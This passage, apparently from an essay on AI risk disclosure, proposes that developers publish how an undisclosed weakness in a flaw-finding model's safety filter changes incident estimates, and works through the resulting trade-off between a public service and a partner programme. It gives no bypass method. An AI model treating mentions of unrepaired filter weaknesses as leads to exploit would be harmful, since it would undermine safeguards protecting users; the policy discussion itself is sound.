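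Developers could also publish a secret's effect on the ranking without revealing the secret. For the flaw-finding model, an entry might read: "An undisclosed weakness in the filter raises our estimate for the public service from two incidents to three. It does not affect the partner programme. An outside reviewer has seen the details, and we will publish them once we have repaired the filter." Readers could then recalculate that the public service would offer 4,000 extra repairs for two extra incidents, or 2,000 per extra incident. A team that values an avoided incident at 3,000 repairs should therefore switch to the partner programme. Attackers would also learn that a weakness exists, which might encourage them to look for it. If the service is already public, the developer may have good reason to repair the filter before publishing the entry.
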